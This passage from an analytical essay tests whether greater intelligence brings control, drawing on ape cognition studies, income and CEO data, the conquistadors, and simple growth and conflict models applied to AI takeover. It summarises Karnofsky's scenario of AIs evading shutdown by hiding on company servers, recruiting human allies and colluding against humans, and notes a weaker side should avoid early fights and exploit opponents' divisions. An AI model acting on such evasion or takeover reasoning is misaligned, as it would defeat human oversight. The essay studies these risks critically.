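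Grace makes the same point by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across an ocean. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than from his own. Bob also belongs to a society that coordinates through banks and instant messages, while the most coordination in Alice's world might have been an occasional meeting of several tribes.

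Human culture explains why Bob is more powerful than Alice, and differences in individual intelligence clearly explain very little of the gap. But Alice and Bob are both human. If a chimpanzee moved into Bob's flat, with his telephone and his bank card, it would have access to the same culture and could use almost none of it, so something about human minds must explain why the chimpanzee cannot take Bob's place.

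### What toddlers do better than apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or care centres, and the children could talk but had not been to school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze, understanding a hint about where a reward was, or solving a puzzle after watching someone else solve it.

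If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much in both groups of tasks. They did not.

| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Children** | about 68% | about 74% |
| **Chimpanzees** | about 68% | 33–36% |
| **Orangutans** | about 59% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees even beat the children at some physical tasks, including adding quantities and using a stick. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans begin life with a special ability to learn from and communicate with others, which lets them acquire their other abilities from their culture.

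The results call for caution because a human ran every test, so the children dealt with their own species in the social tasks and the apes did not, although these apes had grown up around people. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The results therefore show the abilities humans start with, but not how much of adults' lead in physical reasoning comes from culture and how much from later brain development.

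Wide cooperation may have come before better cultural learning. *The origins of human cumulative culture* traces teaching, accurate copying and the division of knowledge among specialists to the social life of foragers, who moved often, had relatives in many camps and cooperated with people outside their families. On this account, social life created pressure for better cultural learning, and the two then reinforced each other.

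### Why a small difference could matter so much

A little arithmetic shows how a modest advantage in learning could produce a large difference in power. Suppose that in each generation a group invents *a* new techniques and keeps a fraction *r* of those it already had. Its stock *K* then changes from one generation to the next by the rule

K(next) = rK + a

and stops growing when losses equal gains, at K = a / (1 − r).

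| Share kept each generation | Final stock with 10 inventions per generation | Final stock with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Doubling the number of inventions only doubles the stock, while raising the share kept, *r*, from 50 to 99 per cent multiplies it by fifty. A species of brilliant inventors who copied each other badly would therefore end up with a smaller stock than a species of dull inventors who copied well. Group size also matters, because a larger group makes more inventions and is less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies. In these terms, the Polar Inuit epidemic suddenly lowered *r*.

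The model omits a great deal, most obviously that old techniques help people invent new ones. But it shows why choosing between "intelligence" and "culture" can mislead. The fraction *r* depends on memory, attention, imitation and teaching, which are mental abilities.

### The long delay and the Neanderthals

Human history fits poorly with the idea that intelligence brings power quickly. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but according to Boyd and colleagues, modern humans spread out of Africa only between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. Klotz estimates that there were perhaps a few hundred thousand humans 70,000 years ago, not far from the number of chimpanzees alive today. Farming began in roughly the last 10,000 years. Humans with brains about as large as ours were therefore fairly uncommon for most of the species' history.

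However, Svenning and colleagues mention growing evidence that earlier human relatives, with smaller brains, had already helped drive some large animals extinct. Skulls also show the size and outer shape of a brain but not its wiring, so an important mental change could have come late and left no trace in the bones. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, the individual explanation would become much more plausible.

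The time needed to build up knowledge accounts for only a small part of the delay of more than 200,000 years. In the model above, a group that keeps 99 per cent of its techniques gets halfway to its final stock in 69 generations, or less than 2,000 years. Something else probably had to change, such as the number of people, the contact between groups, how faithfully people taught one another, or the climate.

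Neanderthals seem to offer a direct test of whether intelligence or social connection mattered more. They lived in Europe and western Asia, had brains at least as large as those of modern humans, and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans arrived. *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes, 2016), a profile of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes them as probably slightly more intelligent than modern humans in raw processing power. But they lived in small, scattered groups. Henrich suggests that they lacked what he calls a collective brain, a population large and connected enough to produce and keep many technologies. He gives a similar explanation for why Tasmanians gradually lost many of their tools after rising seas cut the island off from Australia.

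If Henrich is right about the Neanderthals, the more intelligent side lost, and premise 2 has a serious counterexample among close relatives who competed for the same land and prey. But the evidence that Neanderthals were more intelligent is thin. Brain size is a poor guide across species, since an elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's, and Neanderthals had heavier bodies to control. We also can't test Neanderthals as Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees. Someone who believes that intelligence decides such contests could infer from the outcome that modern humans were more intelligent, but that would be circular. The case shows that the cultural explanation is plausible but can't establish that it is correct.

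### Mice, gnats and ravens

If greater intelligence generally brought control, more intelligent species should control less intelligent ones among other animals too, but counterexamples from Carlsmith and Grace suggest that they don't. Chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, and elephants do not rule gnats. Ravens also match great apes in physical and social cognition, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), yet they have no more control over the forests they live in than many less intelligent birds do.

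These examples show that control does not increase with every increase in intelligence. They are less damaging to the narrower version of premise 2, which covers only agents whose aims conflict, because elephants and gnats hardly compete and a chimpanzee has little to gain from controlling the number of mice. But this defense also weakens the human case, since humans had no conflict with most of the species they harmed by hunting for food or clearing land. Chimpanzees lack the means to affect mice on that scale more than they lack a motive.

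Carlsmith adds that a single human with no tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, despite being more intelligent. But humans as they actually live, with their culture, are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees. They are the only species with anything like control over another species' fate.

### Survival is a different prize

Klotz also questions the value of intelligence by looking at how long species last. Horseshoe crabs and their close relatives have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. Clever animals also died in mass extinctions. When an asteroid killed about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, it helped to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Klotz cites work showing that mammals with larger brains face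 a higher risk of extinction today because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Humans have also made nuclear weapons and may make engineered plagues, and Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of its own species.

Some of these comparisons are unfair. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, most of them extinct, so their age should be compared with that of primates or mammals, not that of a single species. Picking out the lineages that lasted also leaves out the countless unintelligent ones that did not. And the main threats to large-brained mammals today are hunting and habitat loss, so their slow breeding is fatal largely because of humans.

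Even if Klotz is right about survival, premise 1 is about control, and Klotz accepts that humans are the dominant species. A species can survive for a long time without being in control. Horseshoe crabs have outlasted the dinosaurs, but drug companies now collect their blood to test medicines for contamination. An agent could also gain control of the planet, ruin it and die out, and its extinction would not help anyone who had lived under it. Klotz argues that artificial general intelligence would inherit the tendency to self-destruction even if its goals were good.

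### How much of premise 1 survives

Defenders of premise 1 can accept nearly all the evidence for culture and reply that culture depends on intelligence. Boyd and colleagues partly agree. They think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) gives individual learning and creativity a key role in building traditions, but holds that a population of people with modest intelligence can, over generations, outdo any single genius. Since learning and communicating count as intelligence here, so do the social skills that Herrmann and colleagues measured. On this view, intelligence is necessary for human dominance but far from sufficient.

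A different reply to the mice and the gnats is that animals need a minimum level of ability to become dominant. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but not clever enough for knowledge to build up, so their advantage brings them little. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) offers some support for this. It cites earlier findings that cumulative culture appears only above certain levels of individual problem-solving, and itself finds that social learning fails to take hold where individuals know too little to be worth copying.

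The threshold reply supports premise 1 but somewhat weakens premise 2. If humans dominate because they crossed a threshold that no other living species has crossed, their dominance is evidence about contests between a species with cumulative culture and species without it. An AI would face humans, who have already crossed that threshold. To gain an advantage like the one humans have over gorillas, it would need to cross a second threshold, with a new ability that changes what intelligence can achieve as much as cumulative culture did. An obvious candidate is software's ability to copy itself exactly or pass on everything it has learned at once, but we can't learn from the history of animals whether that would be enough.

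Grace points out that a machine with merely human intelligence and no access to culture would achieve almost nothing, much like Alice. But AI systems can learn from human culture by reading, so cumulative culture may not protect humans. A language model is trained on more text than any person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily surpass humans both at extracting information from what humanity has written and at coordinating, which would leave them better placed than a comparison of individual minds suggests.

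Reading in a library like Franklin's can teach only part of what people know. Much of the rest passes from person to person through imitation, custom and practice, and some of it exists only in objects. A factory, for example, embodies the work of the engineers who designed it, and even its owner may be unable to explain how all of it works. Grace thinks AI systems could probably acquire this kind of knowledge too if people gave them the same opportunities that humans have. That condition matters because Bob's power also depends on being allowed to work, trade and own things.

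A weaker form of Premise 1 therefore holds. Humans can decide the fate of most large animals because human minds, unlike those of other living species, can build up knowledge over generations and use it in large groups. This is no reason to think that a machine would gain control just by being cleverer than any individual human. The better comparison is with a machine that can draw on humanity's knowledge, add to it faster than humans do, and get others to act on it.

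## Whether the more intelligent side gains control over time

Premise 2 claims that control of a shared world tends to pass to the most intelligent agent in it. Humans and gorillas are only one test of this claim. Human societies offer many more, because people of differing intelligence constantly compete for money, office and territory.

Grace describes two theories, both of which she calls questionable. The first is that those who already have more control gain still more, and the second is that the more intelligent gain on them. The theories conflict whenever the more intelligent side starts with less control. Premise 2 requires the second theory to be true and its effect to be larger than that of the first.

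### Intelligence and income

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Tarmo Strenze, 2015) collects correlations between intelligence test scores and many kinds of success. They come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The meta-analysis for income covers 31 studies and 58,758 people. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the rough chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also more successful, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

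| Kind of success | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent person does better |
|---|---|---|
| Education | .56 | 69% |
| Occupation | .43 | 64% |
| Becoming a group's leader | .25 | 58% |
| Income | .20 | 56% |
| Negotiation | .07 | 52% |

Intelligence helps, but much more at school than afterwards. Parents' income also has a correlation of .20 with a person's income, so a head start at birth predicts earnings about as well as intelligence does. That gives some support to both of Grace's theories. Intelligence made almost no difference in negotiation, the nearest thing in the table to a direct contest, though that figure comes from only 862 people. Some studies find stronger effects. A Macmillan textbook describes one by Jay Zagorsky, who followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of .30 between intelligence and income, which would raise the 56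 per cent to about 60.

Strenze discusses three explanations for these correlations. Intelligent people may be better at solving everyday problems. They may come from families that give them other advantages. Or colleges and employers may select people by their test scores, in which case high scores bring success only while the people in charge choose to reward them. Strenze concludes that intelligence and family background each have an effect of their own, but direct research on the third explanation is scarce.

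An average over the whole population could hide a stronger effect at the top, where most of the power is. The evidence conflicts. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1 per cent scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found the opposite in Finland and Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. Ability rose most steeply among the highest earners, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

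The two teams disagree more about how steeply ability rises with earnings at the top than about how high top earners score. In Sweden, ability levelled off as earnings rose, at about one standard deviation above the mean, a score that roughly one man in six reaches. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 per cent of earners averaged one standard deviation above men with middling earnings. Almost none of the top earners had very low scores, but some men with high scores earned very little.

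### Politicians and chief executives

Public office is closer to control than income is. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they added results from the army's tests, which nearly all Swedish men took at 18 or 19. On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, so the average member of parliament outscored about 80 per cent of men.

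Elected politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, by 70 per cent of the gap between politicians and the population, so family connections don't explain most of the gap. Scores rose with rank too, from unsuccessful candidates through councillors and mayors to members of parliament. But doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists scored higher than any group of politicians.

Perhaps doctors and academics don't want to govern. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, partly addressed this problem by comparing chief executives with other managers. They had the same kind of army data for 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test, and higher than 92 per cent on a psychologist's rating of qualities such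 as maturity, energy and emotional stability. He was also taller than 74 per cent and better paid than 99.9 per cent.

The psychologist's rating predicted who became a chief executive nearly twice as strongly as the cognitive score. Each extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Together, the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay of large-company executives. Male managers who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company executive, but never reached such a post during the seven years of data, outnumbered those executives by more than 100 to one. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear to be necessary but not sufficient. Some of what the psychologists rated, such as being outgoing, may also help people communicate, which counts as part of intelligence here. A cognitive test alone therefore probably understates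 how much intelligence matters.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. An AI researcher writing in Information Age replies that US presidents are not smarter than all US citizens. Almost every large organisation has a member who is more intelligent than its head. Grace adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

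Hinton was talking about machines "much smarter than us", though, and the gaps between humans may be too small to test his claim. Grace doubts they are that small. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 rating points, and the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at perhaps 400 to 2,800. So humans cover a wide range of ability, at least in chess. But years of practice account for much of that range, and we can't infer from it what would happen if one side were far better than the best human at nearly everything.

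The Scandinavian studies also cover single careers in peaceful countries, where laws limit what a clever person can take from others. People grow old and can't copy themselves. The studies are good evidence that a moderate advantage in intelligence doesn't normally put someone in charge, but much weaker evidence about a large advantage that lasts for centuries or a struggle in which the rules have broken down.

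### The conquistadors

Conquest has fewer rules than politics or business, and small forces have sometimes won enormous territories. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three cases from the early sixteenth century:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, lost the capital in an uprising, and returned in 1521 to conquer it.
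- **Francisco Pizarro** reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized its emperor in an ambush and then gave orders through him. Spanish control was complete only in 1572.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513, he captured ports around the Indian Ocean from richer and more populous states, some of which had more cannons than he did.

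Kokotajlo thinks all three succeeded by combining somewhat better technology with better strategy and diplomacy. They should have failed if control always went to those who already had the most. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it, and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did.

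Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' cunning to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for about a century. Because he gives no evidence that the Europeans were more intelligent than their opponents, the cases do not directly support Grace's second theory, though they count against her first. To apply them to AI, Kokotajlo must assume that greater intelligence could do for a machine what experience did for the conquistadors, and he says only that "perhaps" it could.

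Critics replied that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the conquests. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, and the order of events in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo. Cortés had captured the emperor and found local allies before smallpox reached the capital, and the disease killed people on both sides. The Inca case is weaker, because a state already in turmoil is much easier to conquer.

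Local allies are a bigger problem for the story that a tiny force defeated an empire. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The two sides were roughly similar in size, and at least 98 per cent of the attackers were not Spanish. One could fairly say that the Aztecs' neighbours defeated them with Spanish help. But the Spanish, the smallest member of the coalition, then broke their treaties and ruled their former allies as well, which still needs explaining. Kokotajlo admits that diplomatic cunning is only part of the answer. He suggests that Cortés and Pizarro's ability to claim to represent a powerful state may also have been crucial.

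Another objection is that the gap in weapons was much larger than Kokotajlo allows. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses or gunpowder, and some military historians think that almost any army from Europe or Asia would have beaten them if it could have crossed the ocean. This objection doesn't apply to Afonso, whose enemies had similar weapons, though the Portuguese had better ships. But he wanted ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea.

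Kokotajlo denies that he chose only the successes, arguing that conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". Some expeditions did fail badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four reached Mexico alive. Small forces can take over large states, but the outcome depends heavily on divisions among their opponents and on luck.

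### When one side grows faster

A simple model of growth shows what Grace's second theory requires. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose that one party starts with a share *s₀* of all resources, its rival has the rest, and each reinvests what it earns. If the first party's growth rate is higher by *g*, its share after *t* years is

s(t) = s₀e^(gt) / (s₀e^(gt) + 1 − s₀)

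The party reaches half of all resources when t = ln((1 − s₀)/s₀) / g. If it starts with 1 per cent and its growth rate is ten percentage points higher, this takes about 46 years.

| Starting share | Growth 2 points higher | Growth 10 points higher | Growth 50 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 years | 46 years | 9 years |
| 0.1% | 345 years | 69 years | 14 years |
| One millionth | 691 years | 138 years | 28 years |

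With a ten-point advantage, a party that starts with a tenth as much needs only another 23 years. A lasting advantage in growth eventually overcomes almost any head start, though a small advantage may take centuries to do so. A party can also gain a lot of ground while its rival still owns nearly everything. After 20 years, the party in the first row with a ten-point advantage has raised its share from 1 to 7 per cent, and its rival owns the other 93 per cent.

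In the model, the party keeps all its earnings. Suppose its resources could grow by 15 per cent a year and its rival's by 5 per cent, but someone else takes part of the party's returns. If it keeps half, it grows by 7.5 per cent a year and takes 184 years to reach half of all resources, instead of 46. If it keeps a third, it grows by 5 per cent and never catches up. If it keeps less, its share shrinks, however talented it is. Whether an AI gains control would therefore depend as much on who receives its earnings as on how large they are.

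The most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful, perhaps partly because others often keep most of the gains from their work. An engineer whose design earns a company millions usually receives a salary, and the company's owners keep most of the rest. The conquistadors kept a larger share of their gains, since the Spanish crown took only a fifth of their plunder.

The model also leaves out any advantage of size. Large owners can often borrow more cheaply, buy in bulk and influence the law. If these advantages add more to growth than intelligence does, *g* is negative and Grace's first theory holds.

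### When the two sides fight

Parties do not always leave each other alone to grow. Economists often represent a conflict by a formula in which each side's chance of winning depends on its strength relative to the other's. One version is

chance of winning = (θa)^r / ((θa)^r + b^r)

Here *a* is the first side's resources and *b* is the second's. The number *θ* measures the first side's advantage in skill, so at *θ* = 10 it gets ten times as much out of each unit of resources as the second side does. The number *r* measures how decisive strength is. When *r* is low, luck matters a lot, and when it is high, the stronger side nearly always wins. The table gives the first side's chances of winning when it has a hundredth of the second side's resources.

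| Skill (θ) | Much luck (r = 0.5) | r = 1 | Little luck (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

Even with ten times the skill of its opponent, a large advantage in most human activities, the side with fewer resources has poor odds. It needs a hundred times the skill for even odds, because skill has to make up the whole difference in resources. A side with no resources always loses in this model, just as even the best chess player in the world cannot win with only a king.

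The weaker side can improve its chances by trying again, even if it becomes no more skilled. If a failed attempt did not set it back, a 9 per cent chance per attempt would give it a 53 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. But failure usually does set it back, and an opponent who survives an attack is likely to be better prepared for the next.

The more intelligent side can also win over its rival's supporters. Suppose one side has 1 unit of resources and the other has 100, with equal skill and *r* = 1. If half of the larger side's resources change hands, the totals become 51 and 50 and the odds are almost even, about the same result as a hundredfold increase in the smaller side's fighting skill. Cortés did something like this when he recruited the Aztecs' enemies. An intelligent agent with few resources might gain more by studying the disagreements among its opponents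 than by designing weapons.

No one knows how to convert a difference in intelligence into a value of *θ*. A side could be a thousand times faster at mathematics but no better at feeding its soldiers. The model gives only the size of the advantage a side would need. Whether such an advantage is possible depends on how far anyone could surpass humans at the relevant tasks.

### How much room there is above humans

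One objection is that human intelligence may already cover most of what intelligence can do. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists this separately from the objection that power doesn't come from intelligence. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement, but thinks the amount varies from task to task.

Humans already do some tasks as well as they can be done, or nearly so. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, because either player can force a draw. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be, so a brilliant designer could improve them very little.

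Other tasks are so hard that better thinking soon stops helping. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements ten times as precise would extend a reliable forecast by only 3.3 days, and measurements a million times as precise by about 20. If human behaviour is chaotic in this way, nobody could plan in detail what a person will do months from now.

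But agents rarely need such forecasts. Builders put roofs on houses without knowing when it will rain. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path after many bounces, so he keeps it where he can control it. Con artists work from a rough idea of what their victims want and adjust as the victims respond. Chaos limits plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions much more than plans that someone can correct along the way.

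Slow experiments set a different kind of limit. Suppose researchers developing a drug spend three years thinking and seven waiting for trial results. If thinking took no time, the drug would still take seven years. A more intelligent researcher might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but could not make patients' bodies respond faster. Grace sketches what the world might look like if there were little room to improve on humans. In that scenario, science becomes extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine.

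Greater intelligence has the most room to outperform humans where humans use poor methods or where success means beating an opponent. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so calculators far surpassed them at arithmetic. In a competition, one side can always gain by being better than the other, as long as the other side can still lose. Grace notes that the total gain across both sides may be nothing. Trials may end much as they do now if brilliant prosecutors face equally brilliant defence lawyers, but the result could be very different if only one side has a brilliant lawyer.

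Contests for power belong mainly to this competitive group, which favours premise 2. But the weaker thinker can sometimes choose a contest with a ceiling on how much intelligence helps, as in noughts and crosses, where a careful player can always force a draw. For example, no attacker, however intelligent, can break into a power station over the internet if the station isn't connected to any network. The attacker would have to find another way in, perhaps by persuading a staff member to connect it.

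### When premise 2 holds

Timing is very important when the two models are combined. A party with 1 per cent of resources needs 99 times its rival's skill for an even chance in a fight. If it first grows ten percentage points a year faster than its rival for 20 years, it needs only about 13 times the skill, and after 40 years less than twice. The more intelligent side should therefore avoid a fight while it is weak, and the stronger side should act early, while it can still take its rival's earnings or keep it from finding allies at little risk.

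Premise 2 is most plausible when the more intelligent side can keep enough of its gains and has time to build on them. Its advantage must also be in abilities that decide the dispute and where it is possible to far surpass its rival. A very large advantage in persuasion or strategy could shorten the time needed by bringing in other people's resources. Where these conditions are missing, as they are for most clever employees, the side with more money and authority can stay in control indefinitely.

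The stronger side also has to recognise the danger. The Inca emperor had far more soldiers than Pizarro but let him approach because Pizarro promised that he came in peace and had useful information to offer.

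## One mind against a whole society

Premise 2 compares agents, but the most powerful agents on Earth are armies, companies and governments, each made up of many people with tools, records and money. An AI could therefore be more intelligent than any human and still be much weaker than humanity.

### A hundred thousand people

Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for the speed of his thinking. Grace allows that the project might have needed twice as much labour without certain people, though she suspects that they mattered more as managers than as scientists. She reckons that anyone who expects an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to design better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

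Grace reasons the same way about wealth. A person twice as intelligent as anyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. She therefore expects a moderately superhuman AI to work within the economy, since it would have no more reason to build a private stock of inventions than a household has to rebuild the economy at home.

But people cannot combine their abilities on every task the way they can when digging a ditch. Ten people who can each jump one metre cannot jump ten metres together. Grace makes this exception in a note about mathematics. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty 9, society as a whole cannot solve a 10 either. The first AI that can solve a 10 is only slightly better than the best human, but it has surpassed society as a whole.

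This has already begun to happen. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay by the newsletter writer oliviahelens, mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and such results have since become common. But a proof needs little besides thought, while a vaccine also needs trials and factories, and a government needs people who obey it. An AI that surpassed all of society at the hardest step would still depend on society for the others.

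### People with AI tools

Human ability also rises as tools improve. Grace points out that an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with AI art software in late 2022. If people always have tools that match the agents' abilities, the agents may never gain an overwhelming lead.

Agents would keep some advantages over people using tools. Some abilities might not exist as separate tools, an agent can keep the final goal in view at every step, and a built-in ability is smoother to use than a tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but a large financial decision is worth getting out a calculator for. Grace therefore thinks agents' advantage might be large in rapid exchanges and small in important one-off tasks, such as advanced science.

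The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the important question is who has power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that humans owe their power to technology. Human bodies have changed little since prehistory, yet modern humans can alter the climate, and are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as one more such technology, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than the people who use it.

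Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can use ordinary engineering methods to prevent a capable system from becoming a powerful one. Companies can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They can also follow the rule of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as many factory workers now run machines.

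*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that their comparison is true by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in "people with AI". The comparison can therefore hold even when the people contribute nothing. In chess, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and he argued for years that they beat the strongest computers. According to the essay, the human had become useless to such teams by about 2013. A human who copies the computer's moves still belongs to a team as strong as the computer. That person can decide whether to play and when to resign, but no longer decides how the game goes.

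Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but attribute AI's advantage there to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. They argue that in many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

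The reply cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting. They were still about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters, though a simple extrapolation suggests they will catch up by mid-2027. Catching up would still be consistent with the prediction, which is only that AI will not do meaningfully better. On persuasion, the reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. But people lose little by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests with such low stakes. Protein structure prediction is a better counterexample. Accuracy had stalled at about 40 per cent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90, so humans had been nowhere near the limit.

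In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their main claim that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so customers, companies and governments have many chances to intervene. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, and it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, greater intelligence would not bring it any closer to having a banking licence. They add in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems start to improve themselves.

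These external limits work only while people enforce them. "Least privilege" offers no protection if a company tries to save money by giving its AI broad access. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a person to approve every decision usually turns that person into a rubber stamp or makes the company lose to a less safe competitor. They rely instead on looser supervision, and on market forces to penalize companies that supervise too little.

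### Millions of copies

Grace compares one machine with a hundred thousand people, but anyone who has built one such machine can run many. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). It takes far more computing to train an AI model than to run it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that 10^30 arithmetical operations would train an AI that could do anything a person can do by working remotely. Running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. So the computing used for training could instead provide

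10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

of work, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. If the training took three months, the same hardware could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

Both inputs are very uncertain. The table shows how many copies could run for a year under other assumptions.

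| Operations to train | 10^14 per second to run | 10^15 per second | 10^16 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^28** | 3 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| **10^30** | 300 million | 30 million | 3 million |

If the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people three years, it used 300,000 years of labour. All but one of the combinations in the table provide at least that much in one year. This largely answers Grace's point about numbers, but the two workforces are not equivalent. Most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran industrial plants, which software cannot do without robots or human help. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes.

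Karnofsky thinks AIs could get around attempts to switch off their servers by recruiting human allies to rent others, or by hiding what they were doing on a company's machines. He also argues that having rival companies and governments use their own AIs to keep one another in check would not help if the AIs on every side cooperated against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

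That is a large assumption, which Karnofsky openly makes for the sake of argument. He calculates how large a population of AIs could be, but that gives no reason to think the AIs would act together. Grace notes that AIs might spend most of their effort on the tasks people set them. Three hundred million copies might, for example, write software for customers instead of fighting people.

Such a workforce could still transform the world without a revolt. Patel expects automated firms to win through ordinary business competition, and points out that Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, with many people like him, built a global empire. If Patel is right, premise 2 is more plausible for organisations than for individual minds, and the danger depends on what happens when the most capable organisations no longer need people.

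### Why companies have not taken over

Companies already do things that no individual could, and they have not ended human control. Grace objects that the usual case for AI risk would also apply to them, and she rewrites it with "corporation" in place of "AI". In her version, corporations pursue goals that do not match human values, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they seek power. This reasoning implies that corporations will destroy humanity, but people have mostly been able to contain the problems they cause.

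One reply is that corporations are superintelligent only in some ways. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says that SpaceX designs better rockets than any single engineer could. But a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic, so being superhuman in one field is not enough to make something superintelligent. *Are corporations superintelligent?* adds that corporations excel at work they can divide into human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. No number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move.

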